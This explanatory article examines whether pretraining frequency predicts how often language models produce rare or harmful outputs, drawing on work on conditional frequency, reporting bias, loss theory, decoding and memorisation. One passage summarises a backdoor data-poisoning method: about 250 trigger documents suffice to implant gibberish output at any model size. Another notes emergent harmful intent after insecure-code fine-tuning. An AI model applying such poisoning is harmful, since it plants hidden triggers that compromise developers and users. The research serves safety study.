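# Does the frequency of a behaviour in pretraining data predict how often a language model produces it, and what follows for rare harmful outputs?

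## What is the argument from rarity, and what does "frequency" mean in it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn by predicting text. The argument from rarity is that they will therefore rarely produce what is rare in that text, and will produce it even less often once developers have trained them to behave safely. The argument matters most for harmful outputs, such as a command that wipes a disk or instructions for making a poison. If the argument were sound, a developer could search the training text, find very little of this material and treat the danger as small. Whether it is sound depends partly on how models turn text into probabilities, and partly on which of at least four quantities "frequency" refers to.

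### From text to model to output

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or fragments of code. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of text, called the corpus, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

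Pretraining produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. A base model continues documents. Given half a news article, it writes a plausible second half. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that a base model can also serve as a crude assistant, because if the prompt has the form of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply.

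Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, it gets positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative for undesirable ones. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to reduce harmful outputs. According to Marks and colleagues, developers at Anthropic reinforce helpful and accurate responses and downweight harmful ones.

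Sampling turns the probabilities into text. Software picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, has the model compute probabilities for the next token, and repeats this until the text ends. Settings such as temperature can concentrate the probability on the likeliest tokens or spread it more evenly before each pick. The same prompt may therefore give a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. The generation rate of a behaviour is the share of a model's outputs that show it, given stated prompts and sampling settings.

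### The three steps

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The behaviour is rare in the pretraining text.
2. The base model reproduces the patterns of that text, so it rarely produces the behaviour.
3. Safety training makes the behaviour rarer still, so the risk in use is negligible.

Each step can fail while the others stand. The claim about the corpus is wrong if someone counted the wrong thing.

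The step from corpus to base model fails if the model gives high probability to text unlike anything it has seen. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that TinyStories-8M produced completions with readability scores far outside the range of its training data. In one story, an animal's name turns into a single syllable repeated endlessly. No human would write this, yet the model gave it a high probability, apparently because it falls back on simple repetition when the text no longer resembles its training data. The case shows that absence from the corpus does not guarantee a low probability, but the model is very small and the text harmless, so it does not show that larger models do the same with dangerous material.

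Further training can raise the rate of a bad behaviour as well as lower it. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm humans, which the training examples did not contain. This was narrow fine-tuning, not safety training, but both are forms of post-training, so the direction of the change needs to be measured.

Even a rate that really is low may not mean a low risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can give only safe responses in a small test and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. A low rate also describes only the model's propensity (how likely it is to do something), not its capability (whether it can do it at all).

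### Count, share and context

If a phrase occurs 250 times in a corpus, its count is 250. Its corpus frequency is that count divided by the size of the corpus, which gives the share of the text that the phrase makes up. If the corpus grows while the count stays at 250, the corpus frequency falls.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of examples or their share of the pretraining data determines what a model learns. They planted documents that began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. With 250 planted documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100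 documents were too few for the attack to succeed. The effect of the 250 documents was about the same across model sizes, even though their share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

The experiment also involves a third quantity, conditional frequency, which is how often something follows a given kind of context, as a share of the times that context occurs. In the planted documents gibberish followed the trigger every time, so its conditional frequency was close to 100%, while its corpus frequency in the largest run was below two tokens in a million. Without the trigger the models wrote normally, so a prediction of almost no gibberish, based on corpus frequency alone, would have been right only when the trigger was absent. The gap between corpus frequency and conditional frequency carries over to ordinary rare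 behaviours, but the number 250 does not, because Souly and colleagues built their documents around an artificial phrase and most harmful text on the web has no such clean trigger.

Conditional frequency is also the quantity closest to what pretraining fits. Pretraining makes the next token more probable given the tokens before it, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes this as estimating the conditional patterns of the corpus. Those patterns are too sparse to tabulate for a whole corpus, so the researchers used plain word frequencies as a stand-in, which they describe as coarse. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on four corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. On every benchmark, accuracy was higher for models trained on corpora whose word frequencies were closer to those of the test. This result concerns test accuracy and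 doesn't show how often a model writes something. Corpus-wide frequency is an average over all contexts, so it can be informative overall and still be badly wrong about a particular context.

### Texts that perform a behaviour and texts that describe it

The fourth quantity is the share of texts that perform a behaviour rather than describe it or warn against it. Philosophers of language similarly distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *Bananas have a peel* uses the word, while a sentence about the number of letters in "bananas" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies the distinction to hate speech and misinformation, where an automatic filter can wrongly flag a person who quotes a hateful claim to rebut it. A search for a disk-wiping command likewise counts both a forum answer that offers the command as a fix, which performs the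 behaviour, and a tutorial that prints it under a warning, which does not.

A harmless case shows most clearly how far string counts can mislead. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION, a collection of image captions from the web, and found words that indicate counting in 8.8% of captions. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only 1.7% gave a count of something in the picture.

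Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used a language model to sort three million web pages by intent. They labelled a page toxic if it promoted or carried out a harm, and topical if it discussed one, as a news report or a health page might. The pages came from Common Crawl, a broad crawl of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections that developers use for pretraining.

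| Corpus | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

In FineWeb, pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that are themselves hateful or violent by more than ten to one. When checked against human judgements, the labelling method found 79% of toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic. Errors of that size are too small to explain a tenfold difference, so counting every page about violence would greatly overestimate the amount of violent text.

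Mendu and colleagues then had six base models continue snippets from such pages. The result was toxic 76% of the time after a toxic opening and about 10% of the time after a safe one. Both figures are well above the 2% to 4% of pages that are toxic in the corpora. Two features of the test push the numbers up. The snippets came from a procedure designed to bring out toxic continuations, and after a toxic opening the judge read the opening and continuation together, so toxicity in the opening accounts for part of the 76%. The difference between toxic and safe openings is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest, but only a very large correction would eliminate it.

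Descriptions of a behaviour can also affect what a model does. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When a prompt told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had trained on no demonstrations of this. Counting only performances can therefore give too low a frequency, although counting strings can still give one that is too high.

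### Reporting bias

All four of these quantities differ from how often the thing happens in the world. People write about what is unusual or interesting and leave out what everyone knows, a distortion that Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In their counts from about a trillion words of web text gathered around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by fifteen to one. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million miles, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern to a norm of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should say as much as the listener needs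 and no more, which gives a writer no reason to report that a man has two legs.

This distortion affects the argument from rarity in two ways. People write up disasters, so a disaster that hardly ever happens need not be scarce in the corpus. The dull precaution that prevents one, such as checking which folder a command is about to empty, may go unrecorded because it is obvious to everyone who takes it.

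Early evidence was that models exaggerate this distortion. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models judged common but unmentioned things better than raw counts would, but overestimated the plausibility of very rare things. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models separated impossible events from possible ones more easily than unlikely events from likely ones. It offers reporting bias as one explanation, since impossible events hardly appear in text, while unlikely ones appear too often.

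In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested language models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models such as PaLM and GPT-3 could overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. They found that more data and larger models did not by themselves bring skills like counting and spatial reasoning, which rely on details that caption writers seldom mention, but that training on annotations written to supply the missing information did help. Together, these results may mean that scale corrects the bias where a model can infer the answer from other text, but not where nearly all the text leaves it out.

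### From the corpus to a deployment

Share and conditional frequency are linked by a standard identity of probability. Divide all situations into contexts, so that each situation falls under exactly one. Then

P(behaviour) = sum over contexts of P(context) × P(behaviour given context)

In the corpus, the first factor is how often writers got into that context, and in a deployment it is how often users and their tasks put the model there. A model can learn the second factor from pretraining, but pretraining has no influence on what people will later ask.

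As an invented example, suppose a destructive command makes up 1 in 10 million lines of the shell text (commands that people type to operate a computer) in a corpus. The context that calls for it, say a script clearing space on a full disk, accounts for 1 line in 200,000, and the command follows in 1 case out of 50. A company then deploys the model as an assistant for system maintenance, where each call produces one line and 1 call in 1,000 meets that context. If the model matches the corpus exactly in that context, it still writes the command 1 time in 50, which is now once every 50,000 calls, or 200 times the corpus share. At a million calls a day, the company should expect 20 such commands a day, rather than the one every ten days it would expect from the corpus share.

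The corpus share can also overstate the danger, as in an application that only writes birthday verses, where the context might never come up. But developers seldom know in advance which contexts will come up in deployment. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons to care about behaviour that never appeared in training: inputs can shift between training and deployment, and there are more of them in deployment. *PosteriorBench* (2026) makes the same point about behaviour too rare to appear in testing.

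Safety training changes the second factor, the chance of the command in that context. Suppose it cuts that chance a hundredfold, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. The maintenance assistant then writes the command once in 5 million calls, which is still twice the command's share of the corpus.

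## Why should a model reproduce corpus frequencies, and how accurately for rare events?

The maintenance assistant example assumed that the model matched the corpus in that context, so the destructive command appeared 1 time in 50. Pretraining gives a reason to expect models to match the corpus approximately, because its objective is lowest when the model's conditional probabilities equal those of the text. Real models don't reach that minimum, and for rare events the objective does little to bring them closer.

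### The loss and its minimum

Pretraining scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss, −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 6.9 when q is 0.001. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the corpus.

Suppose that in some context the text continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss there is

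−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.765 nats at q = 0.9, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.611 at q = 0.7. The slope of the curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, so every other value gives a higher loss. A model that put nearly all its probability on A would have a very large loss, because B would come next 30% of the time.

The same holds for any number of options. Write p for the probabilities in the text and q for the model's. The average loss then splits into two parts:

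average loss = H(p) + KL(p, q), where KL(p, q) = sum over options of p × ln(p/q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce because the text itself varies. KL(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. It is never negative. To see this, note that −KL(p, q) is the sum of p × ln(q/p), which is at most the sum of q − p because ln z is at most z − 1. The sum of q − p is zero because p and q each add up to 1. The divergence is zero only if q equals p for every option. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, accordingly treat pretraining as minimising the KL divergence between the model and the text.

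The loss over a corpus is the sum of the losses in each context, weighted by how often that context occurs. The weight does not affect the best prediction within a context, which is why models could learn to write gibberish almost every time after a trigger phrase that hardly ever occurred. But an error in a rare context adds very little to the total loss.

### What it costs to misjudge a rare event

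Take a single context and an event that either follows it or does not. With only two outcomes (a Bernoulli distribution), the divergence is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

When p and q are both tiny, the second term is very nearly q − p. If the model's probability is k times the true one, so that q = kp, the cost of the error is

KL ≈ p × (k − 1 − ln k)

Suppose the true probability is 1 in a million. If the model's estimate is ten times too high, the bracket is 10 − 1 − 2.30 = 6.70, so the error adds 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the average loss per prediction. If the estimate is ten times too low, the bracket is 0.1 − 1 + 2.30 = 1.40, and the error adds 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats. By comparison, giving a fair coin a 51% chance of heads adds 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats, about thirty times as much as the tenfold overestimate.

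The penalty for underestimates is especially small. A thousandfold underestimate adds 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the loss, still less than a tenfold overestimate. The penalty grows without limit as q approaches zero, so the loss discourages a model from ruling out anything that does occur, but it only weakly constrains how small the probability should be.

The extra loss from a wrong probability adds up each time the context occurs. The context has to occur about 450,000 times, on average, before the text is 20 times as likely under the true probability as under the tenfold overestimate, a difference of 3 nats. The same difference takes about 2.1 million occurrences for the tenfold underestimate. If the context occurs only 100,000 times, there is a 90% chance that the event never follows it, and the model's probability for the event then has to come from what it learned in other contexts.

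### Data, capacity and generalisation

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model would need a prohibitively large amount of training data to match the true probabilities exactly. Developers have only a finite sample, and the model with the lowest possible loss on that sample would reproduce its frequencies and give zero probability to everything else. Large models come close to this for passages that the corpus repeats many times. But such a model would be useless for most text, because people constantly write new sentences. A useful model must give some probability to unseen text, and how it distributes that probability depends on which texts it treats as similar.

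Limited capacity also keeps a model from the optimum. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her mind" the same probability in each. It therefore gets at least half of these completions wrong, however much text it was trained on. Modern models can use far more context, but the problem remains for any distinction that a model cannot represent or has not learned.

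### Tests against known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a direct test of a model's probabilities needs an artificial language. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and used its output as the language, because they could compute the exact probability of any sentence it generated. They trained new models on a million generated sentences, then compared the new models' probabilities for another 500,000 with the true probabilities.

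The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Some shortfall was inevitable. For any imperfect model, the log of the model's probability divided by the true one is negative on average over sentences drawn from the language, because this average equals minus the KL divergence. But this does not determine which sentences lose the most probability or where the missing probability goes. It had not gone to the most common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues then corrupted the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, up to 30 times per sentence, and found that the model gave the corrupted versions too much probability.

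As the models trained on 30 million fresh sentences, the underestimation shrank and then levelled off. The models were small and the corpus was tiny by present standards, so the levelling off may not apply to current models. However, the language came from the same type of model as the ones learning it, which should have made it easier to learn than English.

If larger models behave the same way, they will produce a particular rare passage less often than its share of the training text implies, and garbled text more often. Garbled text is mostly harmless in prose, but it may not be in a shell command, where a stray space can change which folder the command deletes.

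In a more recent test, reported in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026), Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues wrote out every whole number from zero to two million in English words and gave each a probability according to a rule. They then drew a training sample a tenth the size of this set and trained a model of 6.3 million parameters on it from scratch. They did this for five rules and measured the KL divergence at the start and end of training.

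| Rule for the probabilities | KL at start | KL at end |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers equally likely | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Probability rises steadily with the number | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave that repeats every 10 numbers | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Wave that repeats every 3 numbers | 0.688 | 0.732 |
| Binomial (nearly all probability close to one million) | 82.1 | 24.9 |

The model did well when a number's wording was enough to determine its probability, as in a cycle of ten, where the last word gives the number's position. The binomial curve looked right when plotted, but its divergence was high, which Ranga and colleagues attribute to the measure's sensitivity to probabilities near zero. Those are the probabilities that matter for rare outputs, so the plot is not very reassuring.

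The wave of period three shows what happens when a model fails to learn the relevant distinction. No word in "twenty seven" shows whether the number is divisible by three, and the model treated all numbers as about equally likely. Under the rule, numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by three have a total probability of about 4.5%. A model that treats all numbers alike produces them 33% of the time, more than seven times too often. A larger model might well learn to divide by three. But the same error could occur with a dangerous command and a safe one that look alike, if the difference depends on something the model has not learned to recognize, such as what the folder they act on contains.

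Ranga and colleagues also found that numbers such as "one" and "twenty", which occur inside many longer numbers, received too much probability as complete outputs. A count of how often a string stands alone may therefore understate how often a model will produce it alone.

### Facts that occur only once

Events that never occur in the corpus can have a large combined probability even if each one is very unlikely. Kalai and Vempala proved this for a certain kind of false statement. Their example is a report of who ate what for lunch, where and when. Such facts are arbitrary, meaning that no one can work out from other reports whether a particular lunch took place.

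The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of things that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next draw will be something new. Suppose a corpus has a million lunch reports, and 400,000 of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. Then about 40% of further reports would describe lunches not in the corpus.

The next step assumes that the model is calibrated. Take all the statements to which the model gives a particular probability. In a calibrated model, that probability is also how often those statements occur in natural text, on average. To be calibrated, the model has to put roughly 40% of its probability or more on lunches outside the corpus. It has no way of telling the true ones among them from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all of that 40% goes to lunches that never happened.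 The simplest version of the bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is

rate of false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. With a million documents the last term is 0.007. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 39% of the lunches it reports are false.

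Calibration is a much weaker condition than matching the distribution of the text. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, and so is a model that gives every possible string the same probability. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce calibration. If a model gave too much total probability to the strings it rates as likely, scaling down those probabilities would reduce the loss, so a model trained to a minimum of the loss should not have this error. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

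The 2023 theorem assumes a corpus without errors, at most one fact per document, no prompts, and no unseen fact much more likely than the others. Kalai and colleagues extended it to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that, in simulations, the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its false statements.

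The theorem matters for harmful outputs because it implies that a well-fitted base model can be expected to write things that appear nowhere in its corpus, often at a substantial rate. Someone who searches the corpus for a particular invented claim and finds nothing has therefore learned almost nothing about how often the model invents claims of that type. But the bound covers only false statements, so correct instructions for making a poison do not count as errors, even though they are harmful. An invented dose of an obscure drug is closer to what the theorem describes, but the theorem gives only a lower bound on the rate of all invented doses together, not a rate for any one of them. Because it is a lower bound, a small share of facts seen once does not mean that the model makes few errors. Kalai and Vempala stress that the bound does not make false statements inevitable, because post-training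 can reduce them, though it makes the model less calibrated.

### When a prompt asks for a given rate

Several papers from 2026 test whether a model can produce outcomes at a rate that the prompt specifies. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 standard distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed a statistical test on every distribution. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) has 448 tasks, and a model passes a task if a lenient test cannot distinguish 100 of its answers from the right distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%.

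A model that favours certain numbers when asked for a random one may still be matching its corpus, because people who answer such requests have favourite numbers too. But the results do show that a model's description of a distribution is a poor guide to what it will do. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to output A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It gave A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. A developer who wants to know how often a model does something therefore has to count its outputs rather than ask the model.

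Base models matched the requested distributions better than instruction-trained models did. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. In three model families, the average error was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 after instruction training. In a fourth, OLMo-2, the error grew at each of three post-training stages, the last of which used reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on text without instructions did not increase the error in the one model they checked.

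Training can also correct much of the problem. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on requests for random numbers. One of their two methods used only the ordinary cross-entropy loss on answers drawn from the requested distribution. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four on types of distribution the models had not trained on, although some models became worse at arithmetic. The cross-entropy argument predicts this improvement when the training examples follow the target distribution.

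### Decoding

The probabilities discussed so far are the model's own, but decoding, the rule for choosing tokens, can change them. The model computes a score for each possible next token, and the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With two options, this raises the odds between them to the power of 1 divided by the temperature.

Suppose a harmful option has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a harmless one has the remaining probability. Sampling at temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. The harmful option's probability falls to about 5 in 100,000 at temperature 0.7 and about 1 in a million at temperature 0.5, and it rises to about 3 in 100 at temperature 2. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the harmful option never appears.

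But a measured rate is usually an average over many prompts, so the effect of temperature depends on how the risk is spread among them. If every prompt gives the harmful option a probability of 1 in 1,000, the figures above apply. If instead one prompt in 1,000 gives it 60% and the others give it 0.04%, the average is still 1 in 1,000, but temperature 0.7 reduces it only to about 1 in 1,500. Greedy decoding leaves it at 1 in 1,000, because the harmful option then appears every time on that one prompt.

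Raising the temperature does not always bring a suppressed option back. For some requests, Jang and colleagues found a gap of more than 14 nats between GPT-4o's two highest scores, or odds of over a million to one. They calculate that turning this into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. It ranks tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, and rescales the probabilities of those it keeps. In the example with two options, the harmless one has a probability of 0.999, so a threshold of 0.95 removes the harmful one. Only a threshold above 0.999 would keep it.

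A rare token can be kept when there are many options. A token is kept if the tokens ranked above it have a total probability below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, any token with a probability above 5% is always kept. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is kept only if it and the tokens ranked below it total more than 5%, which takes more than 50 tokens because none of them is likelier than 1 in 1,000. This can happen at the start of a story, where hundreds of words are possible, but seldom in the middle of a command, where one or two tokens may have nearly all the probability.

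Top-p therefore removes much of the garbled text that models make too probable, as LeBrun and colleagues found, along with many rare but well-formed outputs. But whoever runs the model usually chooses these settings, so the developer cannot count on a low temperature or a strict cut-off. Zhao and colleagues describe temperature 1 with a top-p of 1 as the most common default, and those settings leave a probability of 1 in 1,000 unchanged.

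## How closely do generated words, facts and passages follow their counts in the corpus?

If a model reproduced the frequencies in its corpus exactly, a phrase that was a tenth as common in the corpus would appear in a tenth as many outputs. Short, common patterns come closest to this. A whole passage with a tenth as many copies is reproduced much less than a tenth as often. Recall of facts is often close to zero below some threshold count and good above it. Where the output follows a general rule, such as a rule of grammar, the count of the particular words hardly matters.

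### Words and short phrases

An n-gram is a run of n words, so "out of" is a 2-gram and "completely out of her mind" is a 5-gram. An n-gram model works like the trigram models of the 1980s, but with runs of any chosen length. The probability it gives a word is the fraction of times that word follows the same few preceding words in the corpus. With n = 1 there are no preceding words, so the probability is the word's corpus frequency.

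*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares such counts with the predictions of 1,418 snapshots of language models, saved at different points in training. The models had three architectures and between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The test words came from web sentences that were in none of the models' training data. For each snapshot, the researchers correlated the log probability the model gave each word with the word's n-gram log probability, for n from 1 to 5.

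The correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, followed by 2-grams and then longer n-grams. As the models came to match longer n-grams, they matched shorter ones less well, and this decline was greater in larger models. Training moved their predictions from how often a word occurs in the corpus towards how often it follows the given context, as expected from the cross-entropy loss. Three simple measures (word frequency, n-gram probability, and how close a word's meaning is to its context) together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. This is the highest figure among the snapshots, so it may not hold for a large model at the end of training.

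Plain word frequency predicts a language model's behaviour much less well late in training than early on. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) studied 15,155 metaphorical words in English sentences. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same 300 billion tokens from a public corpus called the Pile. They compared each word's surprisal (the model's loss on that word) with its rarity in the text the model had seen so far, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the smallest model, the correlation peaked at 0.95 after 268 million tokens, less than a thousandth of its training, then fell to about 0.60. Across the finished models it was between 0.40 and 0.61, depending on the model and the source of the word frequencies, and it was lower in larger models.

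Fully trained models predict the last token of a long n-gram better when the whole n-gram occurred in their training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, ran Pythia-12B on 5,000 documents held out from its training. They compared tokens that completed an n-gram found in the training text with tokens where the training text contained the first n − 1 tokens but not this continuation. For n-grams longer than ten tokens, the loss was about 50% lower if the whole n-gram had occurred. A fall in loss from 2 nats to 1, for instance, raises the token's probability from 14% to 37%. At every length they examined, n-grams with higher counts had lower loss. Some of the difference may arise because often-repeated text is easier to predict anyway, although Merrill and colleagues doubt that this matters much.

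None of these results establishes that a model's probabilities are proportional to the corpus frequencies. If a model's probability were always the square of the frequency, the logs would correlate perfectly, yet the model would give an event with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a probability of 1 in a million. The case for proportionality rests on the correlations together with the theory that the loss is lowest when probability equals frequency. That case is good for common continuations of common contexts but weak for rare ones, where the loss does little to correct errors.

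### Whole passages

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes in those probabilities have a large combined effect. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, it completes the passage 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it completes the passage 61% of the time, more than a hundred times as often.

This is one reason to expect the rate of regeneration to rise faster than the number of copies, as Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel reported in 2022. If the rate grew with the square of the count, a passage with ten copies would be generated 100 times as often as a passage with one. Removing nine of the ten copies would then cut the rate by 99% rather than 90%. In the same year, Carlini and colleagues reported that verbatim recall increases with repetition, model size, and the length of the prompt taken from the passage.

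Merrill and colleagues had Pythia-12B write 500 documents from scratch, without trying to provoke copying, and checked which runs of tokens also occurred in its training text. They did the same for posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the training text was collected. About 7% of the model's ten-token runs occurred in the training text, compared with about 2% of those in the human text. The longest match was 376 tokens for the model and 66 for the human text. Many of the model's copied runs came from software licences and routine code. One was a 64-token piece of a licence notice that appears about 45,000 times in the corpus.

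Very short sequences, however, were new more often in the model's text than in the human text (about 8% against 5% for two-token sequences). Some of the model's new sequences may be the kind of garbled text to which models give too much probability, but Merrill and colleagues did not examine their quality.

Copying increased with model size and prompt length here too. Averaged over positions in the output, the number of preceding tokens that matched a run in the corpus was 4.2 for the 70-million-parameter model and 6.2 for the 12-billion-parameter one. When the larger model started from the first 100 tokens of a training document, the average rose to 7.6 and the longest match to 976 tokens.

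Lower temperatures also led to more copying. The share of ten-token runs that occurred in the training text rose from 7% to 29% at temperature 0.5, and to 31% with greedy decoding. A low temperature suppresses unlikely tokens but also makes a model more likely to continue a familiar passage once it has started one. It therefore doesn't protect against a harmful passage that websites have copied thousands of times, and may make that passage more likely.

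Counts are less useful for predicting which passages a model will memorise. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues gave Pythia models 32 tokens from a training sequence and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then tested how well the sequences memorised by each smaller model predicted those memorised by the 12-billion-parameter model.

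| Smaller model | Share of its memorised sequences that the 12B model also memorised | Share of the 12B model's memorised sequences that it had memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 96% | 20% |
| 410 million | 94% | 40% |
| 1.4 billion | 93% | 55% |
| 6.9 billion | 88% | 80% |

Every model had trained on the same text in the same order, so each passage had the same count for all of them, but the largest model memorised many passages that the smaller ones had not. A developer who finds that a small trial model cannot recite a dangerous passage therefore has little assurance that the full-size model cannot. Biderman and colleagues also note that models trained on deduplicated text still memorise substantial amounts of it.

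These studies need models whose training text researchers can search, so none covers the largest commercial models. If the trend with model size continues, those models will memorise more passages with low counts, unless their developers take steps to prevent it.

### Facts and tasks

A fact can be worded in many ways, so counting any one sentence may greatly underestimate how often the fact appears. Researchers usually count how often the two things the fact connects occur near each other.

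Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared phrase frequencies in the Pile with the probabilities Pythia models gave to phrases in four kinds of task. They paired phrases from each question with phrases of related meaning from its correct answer. For each pair, they counted the documents that contained both phrases and divided by the count of the question phrase. This gives a conditional frequency for the answer phrase, where the two phrases can appear anywhere in the same document. They then calculated the rank correlation between these frequencies and the models' probabilities for the answer phrases. They call this correlation distributional memorisation.

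| Task | Correlation | Trend in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Above 0.35 at its highest | Rises |
| Exam questions that test knowledge | Above 0.25 at its highest | Falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning | Mostly weaker than for knowledge | Falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the corpus |
| School mathematics | Not significant | Ranking moves further from the corpus |

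Even the highest of these correlations is modest, so ranking answers by corpus frequency would often give a different order from the model's. However, performance on all four tasks generally improved with the count of related phrase pairs, at least in models above 410 million parameters. More relevant text made the models better at translation, but their translations didn't follow the frequencies in that text. The amount of text on a subject can therefore affect what a model can do, even where it doesn't determine how often the model writes any particular thing.

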